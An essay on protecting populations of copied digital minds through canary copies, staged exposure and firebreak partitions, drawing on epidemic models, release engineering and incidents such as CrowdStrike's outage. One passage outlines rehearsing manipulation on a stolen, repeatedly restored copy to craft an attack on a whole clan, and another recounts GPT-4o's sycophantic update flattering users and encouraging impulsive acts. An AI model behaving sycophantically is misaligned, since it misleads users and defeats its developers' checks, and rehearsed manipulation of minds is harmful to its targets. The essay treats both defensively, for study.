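# Staged exposure, canary copies and firebreaks in populations of digital minds

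## Copied minds and the failures they share

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could therefore exist in many copies at once, and copies of the same mind would start with the same weaknesses, so a faulty update or a persuasive falsehood that ruins one might ruin them all. Two kinds of safeguard address this danger. One exposes a few copies to anything new before the rest, and the other divides the copies into groups with little contact so that trouble in one group stays there. Software engineers and epidemiologists have long relied on both ideas. Writers on digital minds have written a good deal about copying but little about either safeguard, so the case for these safeguards rests largely on analogy and inference.

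### Templates, copies and clans

Much of the writing on copied minds concerns brain emulations. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy of emulations, Hanson (2016) defines an "em" as a computing device that mimics the signals in a particular human brain closely enough to keep that person's mental habits and style. An AI of another design could also be a digital mind. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that some AIs with architectures quite unlike a brain's could be too. Whether a digital mind is conscious affects how much a failure matters but has little bearing on how the failure happens, since every copy of a program has the same flaws.

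Copying needs a saved original, the template. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines putting thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different kinds of schooling and using the best performers to build the template for the next generation. Each running instance of a template is a copy, and all the copies that descend from one template make up its clan. (Hanson uses "clan" a little more widely, for every copy of the same original human, which could take in several templates from different times.)

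Copies would be cheap because the original has to be raised and trained only once. Raising and educating each human worker takes about two decades. A new em needs only available hardware and a data transfer, and it starts with exactly the memories and habits of the em it was copied from. If one em spends 1,000 hours learning a trade and a million copies then start work, the training comes to 3.6 seconds per copy. Shulman describes saving an em regularly, finding the moment at which it worked best, starting a fresh copy from that moment for every short job, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

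Cheap copying favours a few very large clans of copies. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. His forecast assumes cheap emulation, competitive markets and light regulation, and nobody can check it yet. If it is right, the average clan among those 1,000 earns at most a thousandth of all wages, and a society could survive losing that much. The greater danger is probably that one clan fills all the jobs in an essential service. Shulman describes how one saved state, copied billions of times, could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. If that clan failed, every soldier and police officer would fail with it.

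Copies diverge once they start running, because each has experiences that the others lack. Shulman notes that a copy starts with its template's motives and loyalties, but that its experiences could change its values. How far the members of a clan diverge depends on how long they live. A copy that runs for thirty years may develop its own opinions, skills and blind spots, while one that runs for an hour hardly has time to. Hanson expects short-lived copies, which start with the workday and end or retire by its close, to do most em work, and Shulman suggests replacing copies with fresh ones partly to prevent their values from drifting. Both practices would keep a clan uniform, so its members would share the same weaknesses.

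### The same average with a different worst case

A correlated failure affects many copies because they share the flaw that causes it. Correlation can matter more than the failure rate. Suppose, for example, that a clan of one million copies installs an update that gives each copy a 0.1 percent chance of failing.

If each of the clan's 1,000,000 copies independently has a 0.001 chance of failing, about 1,000 fail on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 32. The chance of losing more than 1,200 copies is below one in a billion.

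If the flaw is fully shared, there is a 99.9 percent chance that no copy in the clan fails and a 0.1 percent chance that every copy does. The average is still 1,000 failures, although no result near 1,000 can occur, and the standard deviation is now about 31,600.

Real clans would presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. For N copies that each fail with probability p, where the failures of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (0 for independent failures, 1 for a fully shared flaw), the variance is

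Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

and the standard deviation is its square root. Put ρ at just 0.01 and the standard deviation comes to about 3,160, a hundred times the independent figure. In a population this large, even a faint tendency to fail together swamps the ordinary scatter.

Average losses don't show whether a clan can recover. In a clan of a million copies, 1,000 failures leave 999,000 healthy copies to notice and repair the damage. If all million fail, none are left to do this, and even if a sound template survives in storage, someone outside the clan has to find it and start it. Repeated updates also add to the risk. A clan that accepts 1,000 updates in turn, each with a separate 0.1 percent chance of a fully shared failure, has about a 63 percent chance of at least one total collapse. If copies failed independently, the clan would lose about 1,000 of them with each update, replace them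 and carry on.

AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai argue that its success depends on how correlated the failures are. The same reasoning applies to copies that check one another's work. If a million inspectors are copied from one mind that cannot detect a certain kind of fraud, none of them will catch it.

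### Three routes to a general failure

A failure can affect every copy because the same harmful input reaches them all at once. The input might be a software update, a broadcast, or bad data in a reference work that the whole clan consults. Staged exposure addresses this by giving something new to successively larger groups of copies, with a check before each enlargement. The copies that go first are called canary copies, after the caged birds that miners took underground because gas overcame birds sooner than people. The observation window is how long someone watches the canary copies before the next group's turn. A clan might try an update on 100 copies for a week, then on 10,000, then on the full million. If the flaw is fully shared and shows within the week, it harms 100 copies instead of a million. Staged exposure only works if somebody controls delivery, which is possible with an update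 but may well not be with a hostile message or a piece of shocking news.

A failure can also spread from copy to copy. An affected copy might pass on a corrupted file, or a bad idea that it now believes and argues for well. The number of others each copy goes on to affect then matters more than the number affected at the start. The safeguard is to divide the copies into partitions, which are groups whose contact with each other is deliberately limited. This limit is called a firebreak, after the strips of cleared ground that a forest fire cannot easily cross. If the million copies are divided into ten partitions of 100,000, a failure that starts in one partition can reach at most 100,000 copies as long as the firebreaks hold. Firebreaks don't protect against a faulty update that all ten partitions install in the same hour.

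In the remaining route, a flaw that was in the template from the start takes effect in every copy at about the same time, without any new input or contact. Ordinary software has such bugs, such as a counter that overflows after a fixed number of ticks or a program that mishandles a certain date. Minds might have them too. Hanson expects ems to grow inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries (centuries as the em lives them) they can no longer compete with younger ones. Copies that started on the same day and run at the same speed would reach that decline at about the same time.

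Neither staged exposure nor firebreaks reliably protect against a flaw that every copy already carries. Staging cannot limit how many copies have the flaw, and firebreaks fail because it is already on both sides of them. Partial remedies exist for particular cases. Ems can run at different speeds, so a canary copy that runs ten times as fast as the rest would show the effects of age long before they did, though it would not reach a fatal calendar date any sooner. Resetting every copy to an earlier saved state might put off ageing, but it would restore any flaw that state already contained.

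The routes will often combine. An attacker might send a corrupting message to a thousand copies at once and let those copies convert the others. Staging might limit the first step if the message had to pass through a controlled channel, and firebreaks might slow the second.

### Attacks on a whole clan

The literature on digital minds comes closest to the problem of shared failure when it discusses deliberate attacks. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that cyberattacks may favour "one-to-many assaults", either because many targets share a vulnerability and it costs little to attack them all, or because many targets depend on the same critical infrastructure. They add that much of the expected damage might come from rare events with very grave consequences. The fully shared flaw in the arithmetic above produces the same pattern of long periods without damage followed by a total loss.

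They also see a stronger motive for attack than in wars between humans. Massacring a human population destroys the country's production, whereas a conqueror who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take its output.

Their other observation is more specific to copied minds. Exact copies would let an experimenter search for psychological vulnerabilities and perfect an attack, which could then work on "an entire copy clan". They don't describe the procedure, but an attacker could steal one copy, save its state, and try an argument, a threat or a bribe on it. If that failed, he could restore the saved state and try another. The copy wouldn't remember earlier attempts, so he could make thousands without it growing wary, far more than a human con artist gets with one victim. Once something worked, he could use it on the copies still in service, which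 would have had no warning.

The perfected attack should work almost as well on copies fresh from the template as it did in rehearsal. It might work poorly on copies with years of separate experience, but no one has data on this. Bostrom and Shulman had no copied minds to test and are offering propositions for discussion. The danger also depends heavily on whether the attacker can get hold of a copy. Hanson thinks that most ems would fear the theft of their minds and would have many ways to avoid it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tie the danger of the whole technology to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, and more likely to destabilise geopolitics if computing time is easy to steal.

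Bostrom and Shulman list safeguards against the misuse of such powers over minds, including stricter standards of consent, better cybersecurity, and a procedure that lets earlier saved states of a mind review and veto later changes to it. They do not mention canary copies or partitions. But their own observation is an argument for canary copies, because the clan can learn from one of its own copies whatever an attacker can learn from a stolen one.

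### Evidence from present AI systems

No one has yet emulated a human brain, so the only observable populations of copies are the running instances of current AI models. These instances are evidence about copying whether or not they are conscious.

Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file from a "frozen pristine copy" (quoted in Willison 2024). That file is almost literally a template, so a flaw in it is a flaw in every instance. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, states that because so many people send Claude messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". Anthropic asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the response that is best across all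 of them. One reason the company gives for human oversight is that a given version of Claude could have flawed values or mistaken views, which people need to be able to correct before they proliferate.

The comparison is limited because model instances have little chance to diverge. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), which criticizes *Claude's Constitution* on this point, observes that instances have separate contexts (the text each is working from) and share no memory, and that many exist only briefly to carry out one subtask. It says this makes a model's experience extremely different from a person's. We can therefore learn something from such instances about flaws in a template, but much less about how thirty years of separate life would affect a clan.

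A bad idea can also spread between copies that share no memory, through the messages they exchange. Anthropic describes one instance of Claude sending instructions to others that work under it and receiving their results. Models usually generate words partly at random, so two instances with the same file and the same question can give different answers, and a flaw they all share may show in only a few. A failure rate of 0.1 percent in such a population could mean that one run in a thousand goes wrong on any question, or that every run goes wrong on one question in a thousand. The whole population would fail together only in the second case, if everyone asked that question on the same day.

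## The case for exposing a few copies first

Some copy has to be the first to install an update or hear a new argument, and the clan can only choose how many others do so at the same time. Software companies make this choice constantly, and Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from a handbook for engineers who keep services running, explains why they start small. Most of Google's incidents begin with a change to a program or its settings. Engineers test each change beforehand, but a test environment never quite matches real service, so some defects get through and will reach the whole service if the change is released everywhere at once.

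A major advantage of exposing a few copies first is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong. A tester can only look for failures she has thought of, while someone watching canary copies just has to notice that they are doing worse than the rest. This should matter more for minds than for web servers, because nobody has a list of the ways a copied mind can break.

### How a canary release works

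Google calls the part of a service that receives a change the canary, and the rest the control. Suppose a new version fails on 20 percent of requests. If it handles only 5 percent of the traffic, the failure rate across the whole service is 1 percent instead of 20. An engineer who looks only at the overall rate might mistake that 1 percent for ordinary noise, so she has to compare the canary's 20 percent failure rate with the control's, which is close to zero.

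A clan of a million copies might install an update on 1,000 of them and leave the others as they were. If the change is a new experience, such as a job screening violent footage, the canary copies take the job while the control copies keep their old one. The canaries should work under normal pressure. Google warns that some defects appear only under heavy load, so a faulty release can look healthy at a quiet hour. Similarly, testing a new memory system on 1,000 copies while they are on holiday would reveal little about how well it works when they face a deadline. Whether 1,000 copies are enough depends on how similar the clan's members still are.

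Before a release, engineers choose what to measure and how bad a result must be to stop the release. Google recommends at most a dozen measures, chosen because they track problems users would notice. Limits that are too strict cause false alarms, and loose ones let bad releases through. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the automated system that evaluates canaries at Google for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control and returns a pass or a fail. Its designers left out a confidence score so that the decision stays in one place.

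Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. The system also learns from past releases what counts as normal, so a team that keeps retrying a dangerous change can eventually get it to pass. A clan that relaxed its limits after every bad result would make the same mistake, which is a good reason to write the limits down before the test begins. For minds, the measures might include error rates at work, scores on a fixed set of problems, answers to questions about loyalty, and the opinions of colleagues who don't know which copies are the canaries.

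The observation window has to cover at least one complete piece of work, which takes seconds for a web request and much longer for encoding a video. Frequent releases limit how long the window can be. Google advises running only one canary at a time, so a team that releases daily can't watch each change for a week. If a copy's projects last a month, its window should last at least a month too. Running the canaries at ten times normal speed would shorten that to about three days, provided that their colleagues and customers could keep up or be simulated. Some harm takes too long to appear within any practical window.

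If the canaries pass, the engineers enlarge the group. Google suggests keeping the first stage very small and checking it for obvious problems, such as crashes, then using larger stages to assess less obvious measures with more confidence. The first hundred copies could show whether an update causes breakdowns, but it would probably take thousands to show that the update makes copies slightly less honest.

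If the canaries fail, the engineers put the old version back. This is easiest when the old version is still running alongside the new one, although running both takes twice the hardware. With a mind, rollback means replacing the canary with a saved state from before the exposure. This removes the harm, but it also erases everything else that has happened to the copy since, including new friendships, any skills it picked up, and its memory of what went wrong. Because rollback would destroy the clan's best evidence, the clan should first question a damaged canary and store its damaged state.

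Rollback also doesn't undo the emails the copy has sent or the contracts it has signed. Someone has to order the rollback. That might be the engineers, or it might be earlier saved states, which Bostrom and Shulman would give a veto over changes. Whether the canary may refuse is a question of consent.

### The unexposed twin

Google advises against comparing the canary with its own past instead of a control, because other things also change with time. If a release happens on a Monday, for instance, the comparison might be between weekday and weekend use. Comparing the canary with programs that have been running for months is risky too, since a newly started program can behave differently for a while. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the documentation for a widely used release tool, therefore recommends starting a fresh instance of the old version at the same time as the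 canary and giving it the same amount and type of traffic. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes a typical arrangement with three new instances of each version, in which the ordinary service is left alone.

Exposing a few copies first gives researchers a control that medicine has never had. A researcher can start two copies from one saved state at the same moment, give both the same work, and install the update on only one, keeping the other as a comparison. A drug trial can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, so researchers randomly assign many people to two groups and rely on numbers to even out the differences between them. Even identical twins, who share their genes, have led different lives, whereas the two copies share every memory up to the start of the test.

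The gain in precision could be large. Suppose that a score varies between individuals with variance σ². With n unrelated people in each group, the difference between the two group averages has variance 2σ²/n. With n pairs whose scores have a correlation of r within each pair, it has variance

2σ²(1 − r)/n.

If the outcomes of paired copies have a correlation r of 0.99, a trial with ten pairs measures the effect as precisely as one with two groups of 1,000 unrelated minds each. The estimate applies only to this clan, but that is the clan about to install the update.

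In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines digital people trying things out on copies of themselves first. For example, someone could have a copy meditate for several years, possibly at high speed, and take up meditation only if the copy liked the results. He expects such experiments to be smaller, cheaper and more definitive than those in today's social science. His example tests for a benefit, but the same experiment could also test for harm.

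Twins will drift apart even when neither gets the update. The clan can measure this ordinary drift by running several unexposed twins side by side, and it should worry about a canary only if the canary differs from them by more than they differ from each other. Davidovič and Beyer similarly propose improving Google's system by having it estimate the usual noise from control groups in which nothing has changed.

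A worse problem arises if the canary and its twin can influence each other. Google warns that a canary's reply to one request may alter the user's next request, which may then go to the control. With minds, the canary might talk to its twin directly. If a bad argument converts the canary and the canary converts its twin, the two will agree again and the comparison will show nothing wrong. The clan therefore needs to keep them apart. It also needs absolute limits, which Google recommends for the same reason, so that a copy that starts falsifying accounts fails the test even if its twin is doing so too.

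Engineers sometimes copy live requests, send them to both the current version and the canary, and discard the canary's answers. A clan could likewise play the same recorded working day to a canary and its twin. Their experiences would match only until the canary said something that wasn't in the recording, because the customer's recorded replies would then no longer fit the conversation.

### What the stages save

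Suppose a clan plans to give an update to 0.1 percent of its copies, then to 1 percent, 10 percent and finally all of them. The update has a defect that harms every copy that receives it. At each stage the clan has an 80 percent chance of noticing the defect and stopping. Releasing the update to the whole clan at once would harm every copy. With stages, the share harmed depends heavily on whether the checks fail independently.

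| Largest stage the defect reaches | Chance if the checks are independent | Chance if a defect missed once is always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of copies | 80% | 80% |
| 1 percent | 16% | 0% |
| 10 percent | 3.2% | 0% |
| 100 percent | 0.8% | 20% |
| **Expected share of the clan harmed** | **about 1.4%** | **about 20%** |

In a clan of a million, that is about 13,600 copies on average in the first case and about 200,800 in the second. The chance of total loss, shown in the bottom row, matters more than the average. The clan has a 0.8 percent chance of total loss from a defective update if the checks are independent, and a 20 percent chance if they all share the same blind spot.

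Adding stages helps only in the first case. An extra stage at 0.01 percent would cut the expected loss from 1.4 to about 0.3 percent in that case, but would leave it at about 20 percent in the second. Most real programmes would probably fall between the two. If no check can detect one defect in ten, and each check independently catches eight in nine of the rest, the first stage still catches 80 percent overall. The expected loss is then about 10.4 percent, nearly all of it from the undetectable tenth. Once a clan has a few small stages, it should work on a different kind of check before adding another stage of the same kind.

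The 80 percent is an assumption, and software companies can sometimes do much better. *Gandalf* (2020) describes a system that monitors software releases in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It caught 99.8 percent of the bad releases to the software that manages the cloud, and 94.9 percent of its alarms were correct. If a clan did as well, its expected loss would be about 0.3 percent, even if every defect missed at the first stage was also missed at later ones. But the 99.8 percent is based only on faults that somebody eventually found, and a failing cloud service is easier to recognise than a mind whose judgement has changed.

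Other figures are more modest. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate from Waze, a navigation app, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. At Google, Davidovič and Beyer say their system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They found noticeably more serious incidents among teams that didn't use it, though those teams may have been less careful in other ways. Davidovič and Beyer also struggled to measure the benefit, since nobody can observe an outage that was prevented.

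### When nobody waits for the first result

A 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike shows what happens without canaries. Its software runs deep inside Windows computers and relies on frequent new settings files to recognise attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company sent out a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file crippled about 8.5 million machines, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers question CrowdStrike exec over July IT outage* (2024).

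CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small defect. The software supplied 20 values to a set of detection rules that had 21 fields. In testing, including the stress test, and in the first four live releases, the twenty-first field held a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. A separate validation program might have caught the error, but it was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 values would be present. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in the last field, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed the computer.

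A whole series of checks missed this defect for the same reason, much as in the right-hand column of the table. A canary release would still very likely have caught it, because a crashed computer is hard to overlook. If the company had started with 0.1 percent of those 8.5 million machines, it would have crashed 8,500.

CrowdStrike already staged its larger software releases, trying them on its own staff, then on early adopters, before offering them to everyone. Its settings files took a faster route because they were meant to respond to new threats. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that the company released 10 to 12 of these files a day and had sent the faulty one to all customers in one session (House Homeland Security Committee, *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing*, 2024). A clan could easily do the same. It might carefully test every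 change to its memory but let all its members read the same news digest each morning, although the digest could do as much damage.

Withdrawing the file didn't restart the machines that had crashed. According to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), repairs began by hand, and about 99 percent of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July. Similarly, stopping an update to copied minds would protect the copies that hadn't installed it, but somebody would still have to restore the others.

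CrowdStrike now sends such files to successively larger groups and collects data from each before moving on. Customers can choose whether to be among the first, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024), but a canary copy might not get that choice.

Spreading exposure over time is useless if harm takes longer to appear than the gap between exposures. In the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, six healthy men in London received the drug and two received a placebo on 13 March 2006. Animal studies had shown no toxic effects. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began at 8 a.m., at 10-minute intervals. No headache began less than 50 minutes after an infusion, so no headache could have given warning before 8:50,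 when the sixth man was due for his infusion. Within 16 hours, all six men who had received the drug were critically ill. All survived, two after long periods of intensive organ support.

The trial was loosely staged, since the volunteers were dosed one after another, but the gap between doses was a fifth of the shortest time from a dose to a headache. (A man who received the placebo remembered an even faster schedule, with all six doses given within 20 minutes, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.) Every treated man had lower back pain in his muscles within 95 minutes. A two-hour pause after the first dose of the drug would have warned the doctors, and a full day would have shown them how serious the reaction was, so either might have spared five people.

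A British expert group later recommended that trials of this kind give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for any reaction to develop before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* now has a section on precautions to take between dosing one volunteer and the next. The drug harmed all six men even though they were unrelated, and copies of a single mind would be even more likely to react alike.

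### When the canaries seem to be doing well

OpenAI first tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used, on a small group of users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed the problem. The results of its automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and the old one to others, those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

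The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, so in effect the update was tested on all of them at once.

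A larger A/B test would probably have given the same wrong result. People tend to like flattery, so a test that measures what they like can count the defect as an improvement. This is worse than the cases in the right-hand column of the table, where a check misses the defect. Relying on short-term feedback may also have contributed. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on such feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

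The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Canary copies should therefore receive the same full set of changes as the rest of the clan. If one group tests a change to memory and another a change to mood, neither test shows what the two changes do together.

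A clan that judged updates by how much its canaries liked them could repeat OpenAI's mistake. An update that made copies more agreeable might also make them rate the update more favourably. Comparing a canary with its unexposed twin could show that the canary had changed, but someone would still have to decide whether the change was for the worse. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is its testers' judgement. A clan could adopt the same rule and give the final say to reviewers who had neither received the update nor come from the same template.

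## The case for dividing the population into partitions

OpenAI's sycophantic update did well in both automated tests and a trial on users, and even a clan that tests carefully will sometimes approve a harmful update. But the clan can decide in advance how many copies a mistake can reach. If a million copies live in 100 partitions of 10,000 and very little passes between them, the clan loses 1 percent of its members when a bad idea ruins one partition.

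Firebreaks also slow failures that nobody has noticed, including ones that the affected copies like, because the limits on contact are always in force. By contrast, engineers can stop a canary release only after they notice that the canaries are doing badly. Firebreaks also leave healthy copies in other partitions, who can take over the work and help with repairs.

Contact between partitions has to be very small, though. Epidemiologists have worked out how much contact between groups of people lets a disease keep spreading, and the same mathematics gives a surprisingly strict limit for copied minds.

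### Spread inside a partition

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further copies that one affected copy affects while all the others are still susceptible. It is the product of three quantities:

R = contacts per day × chance of adoption at each contact × days for which a copy passes the failure on.

Suppose that a copy with a bad idea talks to ten others a day, that each conversation has a 5 percent chance of converting the listener, and that the copy argues for the idea for four days before it loses interest. Then R is 10 × 0.05 × 4, or 2. *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) derives R for diseases in the same way, from the rate of infectious contacts and the average time a person stays infectious. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses a similar product for false claims that pass between AI agents.

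If R is below 1, affected copies don't replace themselves and the outbreak fades. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of susceptible copies. Let z be the share of the partition that it eventually affects. A copy escapes only if every affected copy misses it. In a partition of n copies, one affected copy misses any particular copy with a probability of about e^(−R/n). There are zn affected copies, so the chance of escaping them all is e^(−Rz). This must equal the share that escapes:

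1 − z = e^(−Rz).

If R is 2, z is about 0.80, so the idea converts about 8,000 copies in a partition of 10,000. The equation assumes that copies in a partition mix evenly and that the idea converts no copy more than once.

An outbreak may also die out by luck at the start, because the first affected copy (the seed) gives up before it has convinced anyone. Suppose that a copy is equally likely to give up on any day, however long it has held the idea. The next event is then either that it gives up, with probability 1/(1 + R), or that it converts another copy, with probability R/(1 + R), in which case two chains have to die out instead of one. The probability q that everything dies out therefore satisfies

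q = 1/(1 + R) + Rq²/(1 + R),

and for R above 1 the relevant solution is q = 1/R. With an R of 2, half of all seeds take hold.

These approximations work well even in fairly small groups. Britton simulated 10,000 outbreaks among 1,000 individuals with an R of 1.5. The theory predicts that two-thirds will die out early, and 67.8 percent did. Most of the others affected close to the predicted 583 individuals. Outbreaks of intermediate size were rare, so a clan that has seen several bad ideas die out early can't conclude that the next one will stay small.

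### Spread between partitions

An outbreak that takes hold in one partition may or may not reach the next. Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997), in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*, showed that spread between groups has a threshold of its own. They studied people who have many contacts inside a group, such as a household or school, and a few with the wider population. What matters is the number of further groups that one affected group infects, which they call R*. For large partitions,

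R* = n × z × m × h,

where n is the size of the partition, z is the share of it affected, m is the number of effective outside contacts per affected copy (contacts that would pass the failure on), and h is the chance that a seed takes hold. Spread between partitions dies out if R* is below 1 and can continue if it is above 1.

Suppose a clan of a million copies is divided into partitions of 10,000, with an R of 2 inside each partition and 0.0002 effective outside contacts per affected copy. An outbreak in one partition affects about 8,000 copies, which together send an average of 1.6 seeds to other partitions. Half of these take hold, so R* is about 0.8 and the spread dies out. On average, no more than about five partitions are affected, including the first, or 40,000 copies.

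Doubling the partition size to 20,000, with the same contacts per copy, raises R* to about 1.6, so an outbreak that would have stayed local can spread widely. The final-size equation applies to partitions as well as to copies, and it gives about 64 percent of partitions affected in a wide outbreak. Since 80 percent of the copies in each affected partition succumb, the clan loses about half its members.

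The following table keeps outside contacts at 0.0002 per affected copy and varies how fast the failure spreads inside.

| R inside a partition | Share of the partition affected | Chance that a seed takes hold | R* with partitions of 10,000 | Largest partition with R* below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% | 0.10 | about 96,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 0.39 | about 26,000 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.80 | about 12,500 |
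| 3 | 94% | 67% | 1.25 | about 8,000 |
| 4 | 98% | 75% | 1.47 | about 6,800 |

In this example, each member could talk to an outsider only once every 1,000 days, compared with ten conversations a day inside the partition. That rate corresponds to 0.0002 effective contacts, given a 5 percent chance of adoption and four days of arguing. The whole partition of 10,000 could hold only ten outside conversations a day.

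Even this may be too many, because the calculation assumes that copies stay affected for randomly varying times, so many seeds die out early. If every copy stays affected for exactly the same time, the case Ball and colleagues analyse for large groups, a seed takes hold with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. R* for partitions of 10,000 rises from 0.8 to about 1.3, which is above the threshold. Copies of one mind might well hold on to an idea for similar lengths of time, so a clan should keep R* well below the threshold.

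Failures spread more easily when some partitions have many more links than others, as Colizza and Vespignani (2008) found for disease in linked populations in *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks*. Suppose that 100 partitions have four links each, and that all links carry the same traffic. A failure that arrives along one link can leave by three others. If 90 partitions instead have two links each and the other ten have 22 each, the average is still four, but a failure arrives at a well-connected partition more than half the time and has 12 onward links on average. R* is four times as high. Colizza and Vespignani estimated that, for realistic diseases and modern transport networks, cutting travel by 90% would not be enough to stop global spread. Their model of travel was simplified, but it suggests that a clan can't expect much from merely discouraging contact between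 partitions.

All these figures assume that affected copies eventually stop passing the failure on and do not catch it again. If they can catch it again, an outbreak may persist in a partition indefinitely, and *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern* (2007) points out that it will then eventually reach the others. A copy restored from an old saved state would be susceptible again, since it would not remember the bad idea or the reasons for rejecting it. When a failure persists, a firebreak mainly gives people time to find and clear the affected partition.

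Protecting copies within partitions can help more than cutting the links between partitions. Ball and colleagues give an example with groups of 1,000, in which each infected person infects about three others inside the group and one in the wider population. R* is then about 900. Vaccinating everyone in 80 percent of the groups lowers it only to 180, because outbreaks in the remaining groups are as large as before. Vaccinating 80 percent of the people in every group lowers it to 0.5, because outbreaks no longer take hold inside any group. If a clan has a warning that makes copies resist a bad idea, it should therefore spread the warning evenly across its partitions. Coverage also has to be thorough, since the even programme fails if only half the people are vaccinated in just 1 percent of the groups.

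### Ideas that need several sources

A disease can spread through a single contact, but people often want to hear a surprising claim from several others before they believe it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, called the first simple contagion and the second complex contagion. They argued that a single link between distant groups carries news or disease well, but carries beliefs and behaviour that need reinforcement poorly. Complex contagion needs a wide bridge, in which several people on one side know the same people on the other.

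Firebreaks work better against an idea that copies adopt only after hearing it from more than one source. In the example with partitions of 10,000, the 8,000 converts have about 32 conversations with outsiders during the outbreak. If one conversation can be enough, and each has a 5 percent chance of success, they make 1.6 converts on average. If nobody adopts the idea until two different copies have argued for it, they will probably make none. Even if all 32 conversations are with randomly chosen members of the same partition, there is only about a 5 percent chance that any member hears the idea twice. A single convert would also be alone in her partition, and her neighbours would each need a second source before they believed her.

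How well partitions protect against the spread of an idea depends on how many copies handle outside contact. If the neighbouring partition leaves all of it to a liaison office of eight copies, those eight hear the idea an average of four times each and may then argue for it together within their partition. Spreading the same contacts across many copies would prevent this reinforcement, but a small office is much easier to monitor.

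Copies of one mind may need to hear an idea from fewer sources than strangers do before they adopt it. A copy might trust another copy's judgement almost as much as its own, so one conversation could be enough. An affected copy might also send messages under several names, making one source look like several. It would therefore be rash to design firebreaks on the assumption that every dangerous idea needs two sources to spread.

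Thin links between partitions also hinder good ideas. A warning that sounds incredible would, like a bad idea, need to come from several sources to be accepted, so a clan should agree beforehand on a trusted way to send such warnings.

### Partition size and cloud computing

Cloud-computing companies already divide their services this way. Amazon Web Services' *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares the design to a ship whose bulkheads keep a hull breach from flooding every compartment. Each cell is an independent replica of the service, and a routing layer sends each customer to one cell. AWS recommends the design to limit the damage from software bugs, failed releases and overload. If a fault disables one of 20 equal cells, only about 5 percent of customers lose service.

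In a presentation for engineers, AWS (2025) compares small and large cells. Small cells limit the damage from a failure and are easier to test and update, but running many of them is complicated. Large cells cost less and can accommodate larger customers. AWS also advises engineers to set a maximum size and keep cells balanced, since a failure in a cell much larger than the rest could again cause widespread damage. A clan would face the same problem if its most successful partition kept making more copies.

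A partition's size affects both how much the clan loses when the partition fails and how likely the failure is to spread. If the limit on outside contacts is set per copy, a larger partition sends out more seeds. A clan can avoid this by limiting the partition's total outside contacts instead. In the example with an R of 2, spread dies out if the whole partition holds fewer than about 12 outside conversations a day, whether it has 10,000 members or 100,000. But a failure would still affect 80,000 copies in the larger partition, compared with 8,000 in the smaller one.

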